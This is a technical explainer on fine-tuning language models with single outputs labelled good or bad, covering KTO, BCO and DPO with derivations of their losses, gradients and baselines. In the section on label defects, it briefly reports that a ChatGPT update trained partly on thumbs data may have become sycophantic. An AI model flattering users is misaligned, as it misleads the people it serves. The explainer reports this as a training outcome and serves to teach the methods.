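# Unpaired preference learning for language models: objectives and their gradients

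## What is unpaired feedback, and why can DPO not use it?

Unpaired preference learning is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model on single outputs, each labelled good or bad. The family includes KTO, BCO, DDRO, DRO and PMPO. Developers usually apply these methods late in training, once a model can write fluent answers, to make those answers more helpful, accurate or safe. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a popular method from the better-known paired approach, in which someone reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. DPO's loss function requires both answers, so it cannot use a label on a single answer.

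Anthropic has collected both unpaired and paired feedback. When a user of its Claude chatbot clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, the company stores the click with the conversation up to that point. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude conversations, draws on 42,857 of these records from October 2024, of which 75.7% were thumbs-up, and the same number from November, of which 73.4% were. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained on an Anthropic dataset of 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two answers and a mark for the one a person preferred.

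The click log is unpaired feedback. Each record holds a prompt x, an output y and a label, and the log may contain no other output for x. The dialogue dataset is paired feedback, in which each record holds a prompt, a good output and a bad output. "Good" is a weaker label in paired feedback because it means only that the output was preferred to the other one.

### Cheap labels and their defects

*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) argues that paired data is expensive because paid raters generally have to produce it, while ordinary users can rate single answers at a much larger scale. It adds that comparison gets harder as models improve, because raters must tell two strong answers apart.

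Unpaired feedback is abundant because deployed models produce so many responses, even though users rate only a small share of them. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a log of 2.76 million chatbot messages, of which users gave 2.6% a thumbs-up and 2.2% a thumbs-down, or roughly 130,000 labels in total. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports a lower rate among 372 Google developers using an internal coding assistant, who gave about 200 ratings in 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that only about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. They still assembled a million labelled examples, after raising the share of loved messages to 10%.

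The labels have defects that paid comparisons mostly avoid. In Meta's dataset, a "bad" example is a message that got no "love" reaction, but most users who don't react have no complaint. Users also rarely love a refusal, so the scoring model that Han and colleagues trained on these reactions sometimes penalized appropriate refusals. Users choose whether to click, and *Working with AI* (2025), which uses thumbs data from Microsoft's Copilot, warns that people who do some kinds of task may be harsher critics than others. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that liked and disliked responses can also cover different topics, since a model that writes well and codes badly will get its thumbs-up on writing prompts and its thumbs-down on coding prompts. OpenAI added thumbs data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in an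 April 2025 model update, and later concluded that this and other changes may together have made the model sycophantic.

Meta trained a separate reward model to predict Love reactions, then optimised the chatbot against that model's scores. DPO skips the reward model and computes a loss directly from labelled pairs of outputs. The question for unpaired data is whether a loss can also be computed directly from one labelled output at a time.

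### The quantities in the loss

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here π stands for the model in training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers by raising log π(y|x) for each of them. Preference training usually starts from a model that has been through SFT, and a frozen copy of that starting point serves as the reference model, π_ref. The log-ratio

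r(x, y) = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

measures how far training has moved the probability of one output. The unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms. A log-ratio of 0.69 means that the output has become twice as likely, and −0.69 means half as likely. Every log-ratio is zero when training begins.

Averaging the log-ratio over outputs that the trained model generates gives the KL divergence from the reference model, KL(π‖π_ref). It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The order matters because KL(π_ref‖π) averages over the reference model's outputs and generally has a different value.

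The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number into a probability. It equals ½ at zero, approaches 1 for large positive z and 0 for large negative z, and satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, uses it to describe comparisons. Suppose each output has a hidden reward R(x, y). The model then puts the probability that a person prefers output 1 to output 2 at

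P(1 beats 2) = σ(R(x, y_1) − R(x, y_2)).

The predicted choice between two answers to a prompt depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to that prompt doesn't change any of the predicted choices.

### How a pair cancels the unknown term

DPO shares its goal with the older reinforcement-learning methods. It looks for the model with the highest average reward after a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

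maximise E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The average E runs over outputs from π, and the positive constant β sets the price of drifting. The solution has a closed form. Define

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β).

π_opt is the reference model with probability shifted towards outputs with high reward. Dividing by the partition function Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. For each prompt, the objective can be written in terms of π_opt as β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_opt). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL term is smallest when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximizes the objective.

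Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives the equation on which everything else depends:

R(x, y) = β r(x, y) + β log Z(x)

where r is the log-ratio of the optimal model. The reward of an output is therefore its log-ratio times β, plus an amount that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Computing that amount exactly would mean summing over every text the model could write. With two outputs to one prompt, subtraction removes it:

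R(x, y_good) − R(x, y_bad) = β r_good − β r_bad

Bradley-Terry needs nothing except this difference. Putting it into the sigmoid and asking for the model that makes the recorded preferences most probable yields the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

L_DPO = −log σ(β r_good − β r_bad)

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that two reward functions lead to the same optimal model if their difference depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't matter that DPO never learns Z(x).

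With only one output per prompt, there is no second reward to subtract, so the partition function Z(x) does not cancel. A natural substitute for Bradley-Terry would model the probability of a thumbs-up as σ(R(x, y)), but by the equation above this equals σ(β r + β log Z(x)), which still contains Z(x).

Ignoring the missing term, log Z(x), can change an answer's probability in the wrong direction. Let β = 1, and take an easy prompt and a hard prompt, each with two possible answers to which the reference model gives equal probability. The answers to the easy prompt have rewards 3 and 2, and the answers to the hard prompt have rewards 0 and −1. For both prompts, the optimal model gives the better answer a log-ratio of +0.38 and the worse one −0.62. The difference in rewards between the prompts appears only in log Z(x), which is 2.62 for the easy prompt and −0.38 for the hard one. Users' ratings,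 however, depend on the rewards themselves, so the worse easy answer gets a thumbs-up 88% of the time and the better hard answer only 50% of the time. A model trained to make liked answers more likely and disliked answers less likely, with no allowance for the prompt, would raise the probability of the worse easy answer when it should lower it.

Every method for unpaired feedback needs a baseline, a value against which it measures the log-ratio or reward of a single output. Leaving the baseline out is the same as setting it to zero. KTO and BCO use one baseline for many prompts at a time, while DRO trains a network to estimate a baseline for each prompt.

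### The gradient weight

Training changes the model's parameters in small steps along the gradient of the loss, so the gradient shows what a loss function does to each example. For DPO the calculation is short. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of a log-ratio is just the gradient of log π(y|x). Together these give

∇L_DPO = −β · σ(β r_bad − β r_good) · [∇log π(y_good|x) − ∇log π(y_bad|x)].

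Gradient descent moves against this gradient, which raises the probability of the good output and lowers that of the bad one. (The appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization* prints the argument of the sigmoid in the reverse order. The version in the main text, given here, is the right one.)

The gradient weight of an example is the number that multiplies the gradient of log π(y|x) in the training step. Its sign determines whether the step raises or lowers the output's probability, and its size determines how strongly. Under DPO, the good output has weight +β · σ(β r_bad − β r_good), and the bad output has the negative of that weight.

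With β = 0.1, the default in the DPO experiments, both weights start at a size of 0.05, because all log-ratios are zero and σ(0) = ½. The size falls to about 0.012 when the good output's log-ratio is 20 nats above the bad one's, and rises to about 0.088 when it is 20 nats below. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly, and a pair has almost no effect on training once the gap is wide enough.

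The two weights in a DPO pair always have equal size because one sigmoid produces both. In an unpaired loss, each output's weight depends on its own log-ratio and the baseline, so a method can push good outputs harder than bad ones, or the reverse, and can stop pushing them at different points.

### Earlier uses of good and bad labels

The simplest way to use binary labels is to discard the bad outputs and run SFT on the good ones. Each good output then has a gradient weight of 1, however likely it already is, and each bad output has a weight of 0. Rafailov and colleagues tried this as a baseline for summarising Reddit posts, and it did not significantly improve on the model they started from.

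Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of unwanted tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, designed it to stop language models from repeating themselves. In their ordinary model, 43% of the n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens) in the most predictable continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Their loss keeps the usual SFT term and adds −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token, where p is the token's probability. Differentiating with respect to log p gives that token a gradient weight of −p/(1 − p), times a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. At p = 0.9 the factor is −9, and at p = 0.01 it is about −0.01, so the penalty has little effect once the token's probability is small.

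That fading matters because the DPO paper tested a harsher loss under the same name. Its "unlikelihood" baseline maximises log π(y|x) for good outputs and minimises it for bad ones, over whole sequences. The weight on a bad output is then a negative constant, and the loss can keep falling forever as that output's probability approaches zero. On summarisation prompts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" for line after line, so Rafailov and colleagues left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons. This failure is evidence against an unlimited downward push, but much weaker evidence against the loss that Welleck and colleagues had proposed.

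Control tokens avoid the need to push down the probability of bad text. The developer puts a special marker for "good" or "bad" in front of each training text, trains on everything in the ordinary way, and supplies the "good" marker when the model is in use. Bad text still has a positive gradient weight, but the model learns to produce it after the "bad" marker. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared this method with filtering, unlikelihood and two reward-weighted methods. They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch to avoid toxic text, personal information and badly formatted code, using automatic scorers as judges. Control tokens cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and no other method offered as good a trade-off between clean output and general ability across all three tasks.

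Those were small models in pretraining, and the advantage did not hold against DPO. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters with both methods. DPO did at least as well at every size, though its lead was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. The newer unpaired losses compare an output's log-ratio with a baseline, which none of the earlier methods does.

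### Turning pairs into single examples

Most public feedback datasets contain pairs, so researchers who want to test an unpaired method usually create its data by splitting each pair. The preferred output becomes a good example and the other a bad example, so n pairs yield 2n single examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this in most of their experiments and call the assumption behind it naive. The labels record only which output in a pair was better, so a poor answer can be labeled "good" and an excellent one "bad".

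Split data is also more regular than real logs. It has exactly one good output for every bad one, and the good and bad halves contain the same prompts. Claude's users, by contrast, clicked thumbs-up about three times as often as thumbs-down. To remove the traces of pairing, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one output per prompt in some experiments. This halved the training data on UltraFeedback, a public collection of scored model answers, and cut it by 72% on OpenAssistant, another feedback dataset.

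Jung and colleagues labelled UltraFeedback answers directly from their scores. They split the answers into three datasets by the model that wrote them, and labelled an answer thumbs-up if its helpfulness score was 5 and thumbs-down if it was lower. Each label is closer to a user's click because it does not depend on a rival answer. However, the labels still cover every answer in the collection, whereas a real log contains only the answers that users chose to rate.

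## How does KTO build a loss from single labelled outputs?

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) bases the form of its loss on prospect theory, which describes how people choose between risky options. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the theory in 1979 and extended it in 1992. In their formula, an outcome's value depends on how it compares with a baseline, so no second outcome is needed. Ethayarajh and colleagues adapted the formula to single outputs labelled good or bad.

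### Gains and losses of money

In classical decision theory, people value a gamble by the wealth it could leave them with. In prospect theory they value gains and losses, which they measure from a reference point, usually what they already have. For an outcome z and a reference point z0, the value function of Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, is

v(z) = (z − z0)^α if z ≥ z0

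v(z) = −λ · (z0 − z)^α if z < z0.

To estimate the constants, they had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure sums of money over three one-hour sessions. They fitted the function to each student separately, and the median estimates were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25.

Take a coin flip that wins or loses $100. With the median constants, the gain has a value of 57.5 and the loss a value of −129.5. Most people would therefore refuse the flip, although its average payoff is zero. This is loss aversion, and λ sets its strength. The students' direct answers point the same way: to accept an even chance of losing $100, they wanted a median prize of $202. (The fitted function gives a higher figure, about $250 if the win and the loss count equally.)

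The exponent α produces diminishing sensitivity. The first $100 of gain adds 57.5 to the value, and the second adds only 48.4. Losses work the same way, so the curve is concave for gains and convex for losses, and it flattens farther from the reference point in both directions.

Two problems from the experiment show the effect of the reference point. In the first, students started with an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. When the possible loss grew by $30, they wanted the prize to grow by $62. The second problem added $70 to every fixed amount, so that each gamble offered only gains. When the smaller prize shrank by $30, the students wanted the larger one to grow by $29. The $30 change was the same in both problems, but in the second it reduced a gain instead of increasing a loss.

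Prospect theory also has a weighting function, which captures people's tendency to overweight small probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave it out of KTO, arguing that people never see the full range of a model's possible outputs and their probabilities. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) later restored a version of it in *Humanline*. Their variant clips the loss, removing the gradient from any token whose probability has risen or fallen by a factor of more than about 4.5 relative to the reference model, and it keeps updating the reference model during training. On a fixed dataset, the variant performed about as well as ordinary KTO did on fresh samples from the model. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, and the clipping, which they derive from probability weighting, was needed only to close the remaining gap.

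### From dollars to log-ratios

KTO measures gains and losses in the log-ratio r instead of dollars. An output counts as a gain if training has raised its log-ratio above a baseline z0, and as a loss if its log-ratio is below z0.

The analogy with prospect theory is weakest where the log-ratio replaces money. Tversky and Kahneman's students could see the sums they were choosing between, but a user who clicks thumbs-up sees only the text, not the log-ratio. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that a value function for money is "almost certainly different" from people's sense of how good a text is, and Liu and colleagues say there is no guarantee that prospect theory carries over to generated text. The 1992 measurements therefore explain where the loss came from, but they are not evidence that it describes the people who supply the labels.

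KTO also replaces the power function with the logistic function σ, because the exponent α makes training numerically unstable. The slope of the power function for gains is α(z − z0)^(α−1), which grows without limit as z approaches z0 because α is below 1. Training starts at z = z0, since every log-ratio and the baseline are initially zero. The logistic function has a similar S-shape, concave above the baseline and convex below it, but its slope is finite everywhere.

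The two curves have very different slopes far from the baseline. At a distance of 100 nats, the power function still has 58% of the slope it has at 1 nat, while the logistic function with β = 0.1 has less than 0.02% of its maximum slope. KTO's strong saturation therefore comes from the logistic function, and the experiments with money do not support it.

The constant β sets how soon the curve flattens. Ethayarajh and colleagues interpret a larger β as more risk aversion over gains and more risk seeking over losses. They recommend 0.1 in most cases, lower values for a model that has already been fine-tuned on the same data, and values up to 0.5 for a reference model that already performs very well.

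Finally, two constants replace λ: λ_D for good ("desirable") outputs and λ_U for bad ("undesirable") ones. Both are 1 by default, and developers can change them when one label is much more common than the other. The full loss is the average over all labelled examples of

λ_y − v(x, y),

where λ_y is the constant for the example's label and

v(x, y) = λ_D · σ(β(r − z0)) if y is good

v(x, y) = λ_U · σ(β(z0 − r)) if y is bad.

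The leading λ_y keeps the loss from going below zero and has no effect on the gradient. With u = β(r − z0), and using 1 − σ(−u) = σ(u), the loss for one example becomes

λ_D · (1 − σ(u)) if y is good

λ_U · σ(u) if y is bad.

*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) gives the loss in this compact form. The loss approaches zero as a good output's log-ratio rises far above the baseline or a bad output's falls far below it. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* documentation, which covers a widely used implementation, writes the loss as a weight times (1 − v), with the λ constants taken out of v. An early draft of the KTO paper also kept these constants separate, and the two versions are algebraically identical.

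### The label chooses the branch

In KTO, the label determines which of the two lines applies, whereas in the function for money the sign of z − z0 does. Some descriptions of KTO confuse these two rules. *SeaPO* (2025), a paper on preference training with deliberately introduced errors, puts the 1992 power function inside the KTO loss, so that the label affects only the constant λ_y. This function increases with r on both sides of z0, so minimising the loss as printed would make every output more likely, including the bad ones.

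The sign and the label agree only when every good output is above the baseline and every bad output is below it. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume this will be true once training has converged, and λ_D and λ_U would then have the same role as the original λ. Earlier in training, a good output can be below the baseline but is still weighted by λ_D. They suggest that a future version could use a larger λ_D for good outputs that are below the baseline, but they did not build one.

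### Deriving the gradient

The gradient follows from the compact form in three steps. Start with a good output, whose loss is λ_D · (1 − σ(u)).

The derivative of σ(u) is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), so the derivative of the loss with respect to u is −λ_D · σ(u)(1 − σ(u)).

KTO treats z0 as a constant when computing the gradient, so the derivative of u = β(r − z0) with respect to r is β.

Last, the reference model is frozen, so the gradient of r is the gradient of log π(y|x). Multiplying the three pieces gives

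∇loss = −λ_D · β · σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) · ∇log π(y|x).

For a bad output the loss is λ_U · σ(u), and the same steps give

∇loss = +λ_U · β · σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) · ∇log π(y|x).

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the gradient weight is +λ_D · β · σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) for a good output, which becomes more likely, and −λ_U · β · σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) for a bad one, which becomes less likely. The baseline appears only inside u, so it can change the size of an update but not its direction.

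The product σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) has its maximum of ¼ at u = 0. With β = 0.1 and both λ constants at 1, every example starts training with a weight of size 0.025, half the starting size in DPO. The size falls to 0.0105 at 20 nats from the baseline and to 0.0007 at 50 nats, in either direction, because the product has the same value at u and −u. A good output 50 nats below the baseline therefore gets the same small weight as one 50 nats above it, whereas DPO gives the largest weights to the pairs that the model orders most wrongly. Small weights at both extremes can protect a model from wrong labels, but they can also stop it from learning hard examples.

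The learning rate multiplies these weights, and published advice on it conflicts. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the DPO default they cite, because log-ratios tend to be smaller in KTO. They warn that if the rate is too high, the log-ratios of good and bad outputs both fall. Hugging Face advises a rate of at most 1 × 10⁻⁶ for most models when β is 0.1.

### The baseline z0

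KTO defines the baseline for a prompt x as the KL divergence of the current model from the reference model:

z0 = KL(π(y′|x) ‖ π_ref(y′|x))

KTO's reference point is the average log-ratio of the outputs y′ that the current model would write for x. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify it by assuming that people judge an output against all the outputs the model could have given. DPO instead compares a good output with one rejected output.

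The definition has a useful property that connects it with the partition function Z(x), the term that a single output cannot cancel. For the optimal model in the DPO derivation, R(x, y) = β r + β log Z(x). Averaging both sides over that model's outputs gives E[R] = β z0 + β log Z(x). Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

β(r − z0) = R(x, y) − E[R(x, y′)].

At the optimum, u is the reward of an output minus the average reward of the model's outputs to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. In practice it does not cancel fully, because KTO only estimates z0. Computing z0 exactly would require sampling many outputs for every prompt, which is slow.

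KTO uses a cheap estimate instead. Training processes examples in small groups called microbatches. For a microbatch of m examples, KTO shifts the outputs by one place, so that prompt x_1 goes with output y_2, x_2 with y_3, and so on until x_m goes with y_1. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero:

ẑ0 = max(0, (1/m) · [r(x_1, y_2) + r(x_2, y_3) + … + r(x_m, y_1)])

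Every example in the microbatch shares this estimate. Computing it requires an extra pass through the model, since training doesn't otherwise need the mismatched log-ratios. Averaging the log-ratios of the matched pairs would avoid this pass, but Ethayarajh and colleagues don't do this because people often choose training outputs as clear examples of good or bad answers, and such outputs have unusually large log-ratios.

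The estimate is biased for two reasons. KL divergence averages over the model's own answers to a prompt, whereas the mismatched outputs come from the dataset and answer other prompts. KL divergence is also never negative, so KTO sets negative averages to zero, which reduces random variation but adds an upward bias. Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that human baselines are biased too, since a person who has just rated several answers will probably give them too much weight when judging the next one. They offer this as an analogy and do not measure the baselines that raters use.

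A microbatch needs at least two examples for the shift to work. Hugging Face recommends at least four and points out that a large overall batch doesn't help if the microbatches are small, because KTO estimates the baseline separately in each one.

KTO does not backpropagate through z0, which Ethayarajh and colleagues say makes training more stable. If it did, each good example would push down the probability of the mismatched pairs, because the loss on a good output falls when z0 falls. Each bad example would make the model more likely to answer a prompt with text written for a different one, since the loss on a bad output falls when z0 rises.

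Treating z0 as a constant also means that the gradient has no term penalising a growing KL divergence. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain KTO intuitively by saying that if the model raises the log-ratio of a good output in a blunt way, the KL term rises as well and there is no progress. That is true of the loss value, but in the gradient a rising baseline keeps good outputs from saturating. With β = 0.1, a good output with a log-ratio of 20 has a weight of 0.0105 if the baseline is zero, but 0.025 if the baseline has also risen to 20. Bad outputs with negative log-ratios saturate sooner, because a higher baseline is further from their log-ratios.

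Developers can sometimes set z0 to zero and skip the extra pass. Ethayarajh and colleagues allow this when the reference model has already had SFT on the same outputs that KTO will use as good examples. The model then has little left to learn from the good outputs, and it tends to spread the probability it removes from bad outputs over many others, so the KL estimate soon approaches zero. Without such SFT, they consider the estimate necessary. Hugging Face's library also offers a related loss that uses no KL estimate, intended for data whose good outputs are better than the model's default outputs.

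### One batch by hand

Suppose a microbatch contains two good and two bad examples, β is 0.1, and both λ constants are 1. The mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 5, −3, 7 and −1. Their average is 2, so ẑ0 = 2.

The first output is good and has a log-ratio of 12. That gives u = 0.1 × (12 − 2) = 1 and σ(1) = 0.731. The loss is 1 − 0.731 = 0.269, and the gradient weight is 0.1 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.0197. The same calculation for all four outputs gives:

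| Output | Label | r | u | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | good | 12 | 1 | 0.27 | +0.0197 |
| y_2 | bad | −28 | −3 | 0.05 | −0.0045 |
| y_3 | good | −18 | −2 | 0.88 | +0.0105 |
| y_4 | bad | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.0250 |

The batch loss is the average, 0.42. Output y_3, a good answer that the model has made much less likely, has by far the largest loss, but its push is only about half as strong as that of y_1, which the model already favours. The push is strongest on y_4, a bad output exactly on the baseline.

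Errors in the baseline have little effect here. If the estimate had been 0 instead of 2, no weight would have changed by more than 20%. The same error has a larger effect when β is larger. At β = 0.5, it would reduce the weight of y_1 by over 60%.

A different kind of baseline can change the weights considerably. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, apply KTO to models that write by refining a whole text at once. Estimating probabilities for such models takes a lot of computation, so they drop the mismatched pairs and use the average log-ratio of the batch's own examples as the baseline. They prove that, among baselines that use a single number per batch, this one minimises the estimation noise in the centred log-ratios. In the batch above, it would be −8, whereas a KL divergence cannot be negative. The weight of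 y_1 would drop to 0.0105, and the weight of y_3, the good output that the model had made less likely, would rise to 0.0197 and become the larger of the two.

### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO and DPO in a common family, which they call human-aware losses, or HALOs. The name is modelled on "hardware-aware" methods, and they say explicitly that it does not mean a loss function is fully aware of human behaviour. A loss is a HALO if it can be written as

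average over the data of [a · v(l(y) · r(x, y) − E_Q[l(y′) · r(x, y′)])] + C.

Here l is a positive scaling factor, and Q is a distribution over outputs y′ that supplies the baseline. The value function v can be any non-decreasing function, the coefficient a can be any nonzero number, and C is a constant. v and a may vary between examples. Only Q may depend on the trained model or the reference model. This definition comes from the current version of the paper, which revises the proofs and theoretical wording of the version published in 2024, so older summaries may state it differently.

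KTO fits this form with l = 1, Q equal to the current model and v(z) = σ(βz). The coefficient a is −λ_D for good outputs and +λ_U for bad ones. Because v may not decrease, the loss can push bad outputs down only if a changes sign.

To fit DPO into the definition, treat the prompt and the bad output together as the input, and the good output as the only output. Let Q put all its probability on the bad output, so that the bad output's log-ratio becomes the baseline. With l = β, v(z) = log σ(z), a = −1 and C = 0, the expression becomes

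−log σ(β r_good − β r_bad),

which is the DPO loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that PPO-Clip is a HALO. PPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers traditionally use with a separate reward model, and PPO-Clip is its standard form, which limits how far each update can move the model.

The definition of a human-aware loss does not require greater sensitivity to losses than to gains, or diminishing sensitivity in either direction, so even a straight line qualifies as a value function. With v(z) = z, KTO gives every good output the same constant upward push and every bad output the same constant downward push, however far the model has already moved. The "unlikelihood" baseline that failed in the DPO experiments applies the same kind of push. When Ethayarajh and colleagues tried this version of KTO, it scored 6.1 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks,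 against 52.6 for standard KTO.

A loss outside the family can also have the same gradient as one inside it, so exclusion is little guide to how a loss trains a model. If the trained model and the reference model are the same, every log-ratio is zero, so a HALO must have the same value whichever model that is. Ethayarajh and colleagues use this test to exclude SFT with control tokens, whose loss, −log π(y|x), varies from model to model. But adding log π_ref(y|x) turns that loss into −r without changing the gradient, because the added term is fixed during training. The new loss is a HALO, with v(z) = z, a = −1 and a baseline of zero. A suitable Q always exists because the average log-ratio is never negative over the trained model's outputs and never positive over the reference model's, so some mixture of the two averages to zero.

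The experimental evidence for HALOs comes from comparing four methods. Ethayarajh and colleagues had compared DPO with control tokens, and they added a second HALO, a simplified PPO trained on a fixed dataset, and a second non-HALO, SLiC, which adds a language-modelling term to a loss on pairs. Again, the HALOs did significantly better only in the larger models. The methods differ in many ways besides whether they are HALOs, and the researchers say it is difficult to tell whether being a HALO is useful. PPO performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest, Llama-30B, even though its only rewards were +1 for a good output and −1 for a bad one. This suggested that a binary signal might be enough, and Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO to use one.

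## Can preferences be learned by training a good-versus-bad classifier?

Logistic regression is the usual way to tell two labelled groups apart. A classifier computes a number called the logit for each item, and σ(logit) is its estimate of the probability that the item is good. The cross-entropy loss is −log σ(logit) for a good item and −log σ(−logit) for a bad one, so the loss is largest when the classifier is confident and wrong.

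A developer could train a separate classifier on thumbs data, as Meta did with its Love reactions. BCO and DDRO instead calculate the classifier's logit from the language model's probabilities, so training the classifier changes what the model writes. They use different formulas for the logit, which lead to different models on the same data.

### The BCO loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss

BCO (Binary Classifier Optimization) uses the logit β r − δ. The product β r is the reward that DPO assigns to an output, and δ is the baseline, which Jung and colleagues call the reward shift. KTO's baseline sits inside the bracket, in β(r − z0), so δ corresponds to β z0. The loss is the average of

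−log σ(β r − δ) over good outputs, plus the average of

−log σ(δ − β r) over bad outputs.

To compare this with DPO, take a good and a bad output to the same prompt and define a = β r_good − δ and b = δ − β r_bad. The shift cancels in the sum, so a + b = β r_good − β r_bad, which is the quantity inside the sigmoid in DPO. Since −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^−z), the BCO loss for the two outputs is

log[(1 + e^−a)(1 + e^−b)] = log(1 + e^−(a+b) + e^−a + e^−b).

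The DPO loss for the pair is log(1 + e^−(a+b)). The extra terms e^−a and e^−b are positive, so the BCO loss is always larger, whatever the value of δ. (The first draft of the BCO paper has a slip in this expansion. The version that Jung and colleagues published in July 2025 has it right.)

This upper bound on the DPO loss is useful because the BCO loss has a separate term for each output, so a developer can reduce the bound without paired outputs. But the inequality holds for any pairing of a good output with a bad one, even a good poem with a bad computer program. BCO also trains the model to separate outputs to different prompts, which DPO never compares.

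### The best shift and the remaining gap

For a given pair, a + b does not depend on δ, so the best shift is the one that makes e^−a + e^−b smallest. An arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean, which gives

e^−a + e^−b ≥ 2e^−(a+b)/2,

with equality when a = b. Solving a = b for the shift gives δ = (β r_good + β r_bad)/2, the midpoint of the two rewards.

The shift matters most when training has made both outputs less likely. Suppose the good output has a reward of −3 and the bad one −6. The good output already has the higher reward, so the DPO loss is only 0.05. Without a shift, the classifier classifies the good output as bad, and the BCO loss is 3.05. With the shift set to the midpoint, −4.5, the BCO loss is 0.40.

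Even the best shift leaves a gap. If m is the reward of the good output minus that of the bad one, the BCO loss at the midpoint is 2 log(1 + e^−m/2):

| m | DPO loss | BCO loss at the midpoint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.018 | 4.254 | 0.236 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.254 | 0.236 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

The gap between the BCO and DPO losses is widest at the start of training and shrinks as the pair separates, but their ratio grows. At m = 8, the BCO loss is more than 100 times as large as the DPO loss. BCO keeps pushing apart pairs that DPO has almost stopped training on. Jung and colleagues list as a limitation of their method that minimising an upper bound does not always minimise the loss beneath it.

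### Estimating the shift from unpaired data

Unpaired data has no pair midpoints, so Jung and colleagues use a single δ for the whole dataset, halfway between the average rewards of the good and bad outputs. This reasonably approximates the best single shift, ½ log(E[e^(β r_bad)] / E[e^(−β r_good)]). The two agree when the rewards within each group are equal. Otherwise, the exponentials make the best shift depend more on good outputs with very low rewards and bad outputs with very high ones.

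A small batch may contain only one or two bad outputs, which makes its midpoint noisy. BCO therefore uses an exponential moving average for δ. After each batch, it combines the old value with the latest estimate, giving most of the weight to the old value.

The most widely available implementation defines δ slightly differently, as the moving average of all rewards regardless of label, according to Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* documentation. This equals the midpoint between the good and bad averages when there are equal numbers of good and bad outputs, but otherwise it moves towards the average of the larger group. For example, if good outputs average +1 and bad ones −1, the midpoint is 0, but with three good outputs for every bad one, roughly the ratio in Claude's click log, the overall average is 0.5.

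Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, had this problem when they trained a model to write like one user. They treated that user's texts as good and other people's as bad, so bad examples far outnumbered good ones. They fix this by keeping a separate moving average for each label and setting δ halfway between them. They present this as a change to BCO, but it is closer to the published formula than the library's version is. Imbalance also affects the loss. Jung and colleagues repeated good examples to keep training stable when only 39% of their examples were good.

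Their measurements support using a shift. With it, the error term e^−a + e^−b stayed smaller during training, and the model moved about as far from the reference model as under DPO. Without it, the model stayed much closer to the reference model, as it did under KTO, and gave worse answers. They attribute the KTO result to its rule that the baseline can't be negative, and report that z0 fell to zero early in their runs.

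Jung and colleagues' explanation is that the average reward should become negative as the model learns. Over outputs sampled from the reference model, the average of β r equals −β KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative once the model differs from the reference. Applying this to the training data assumes that the data resembles the reference model's output. That is doubtful for the bad outputs, because they had run SFT only on the good ones.

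### One shift cannot fit every prompt

The bound leaves the problem of the partition function Z(x) unsolved. If a thumbs-up has probability σ(β r + β log Z(x)) at the optimum, BCO's logit is correct only when δ = −β log Z(x), a value that differs between prompts.

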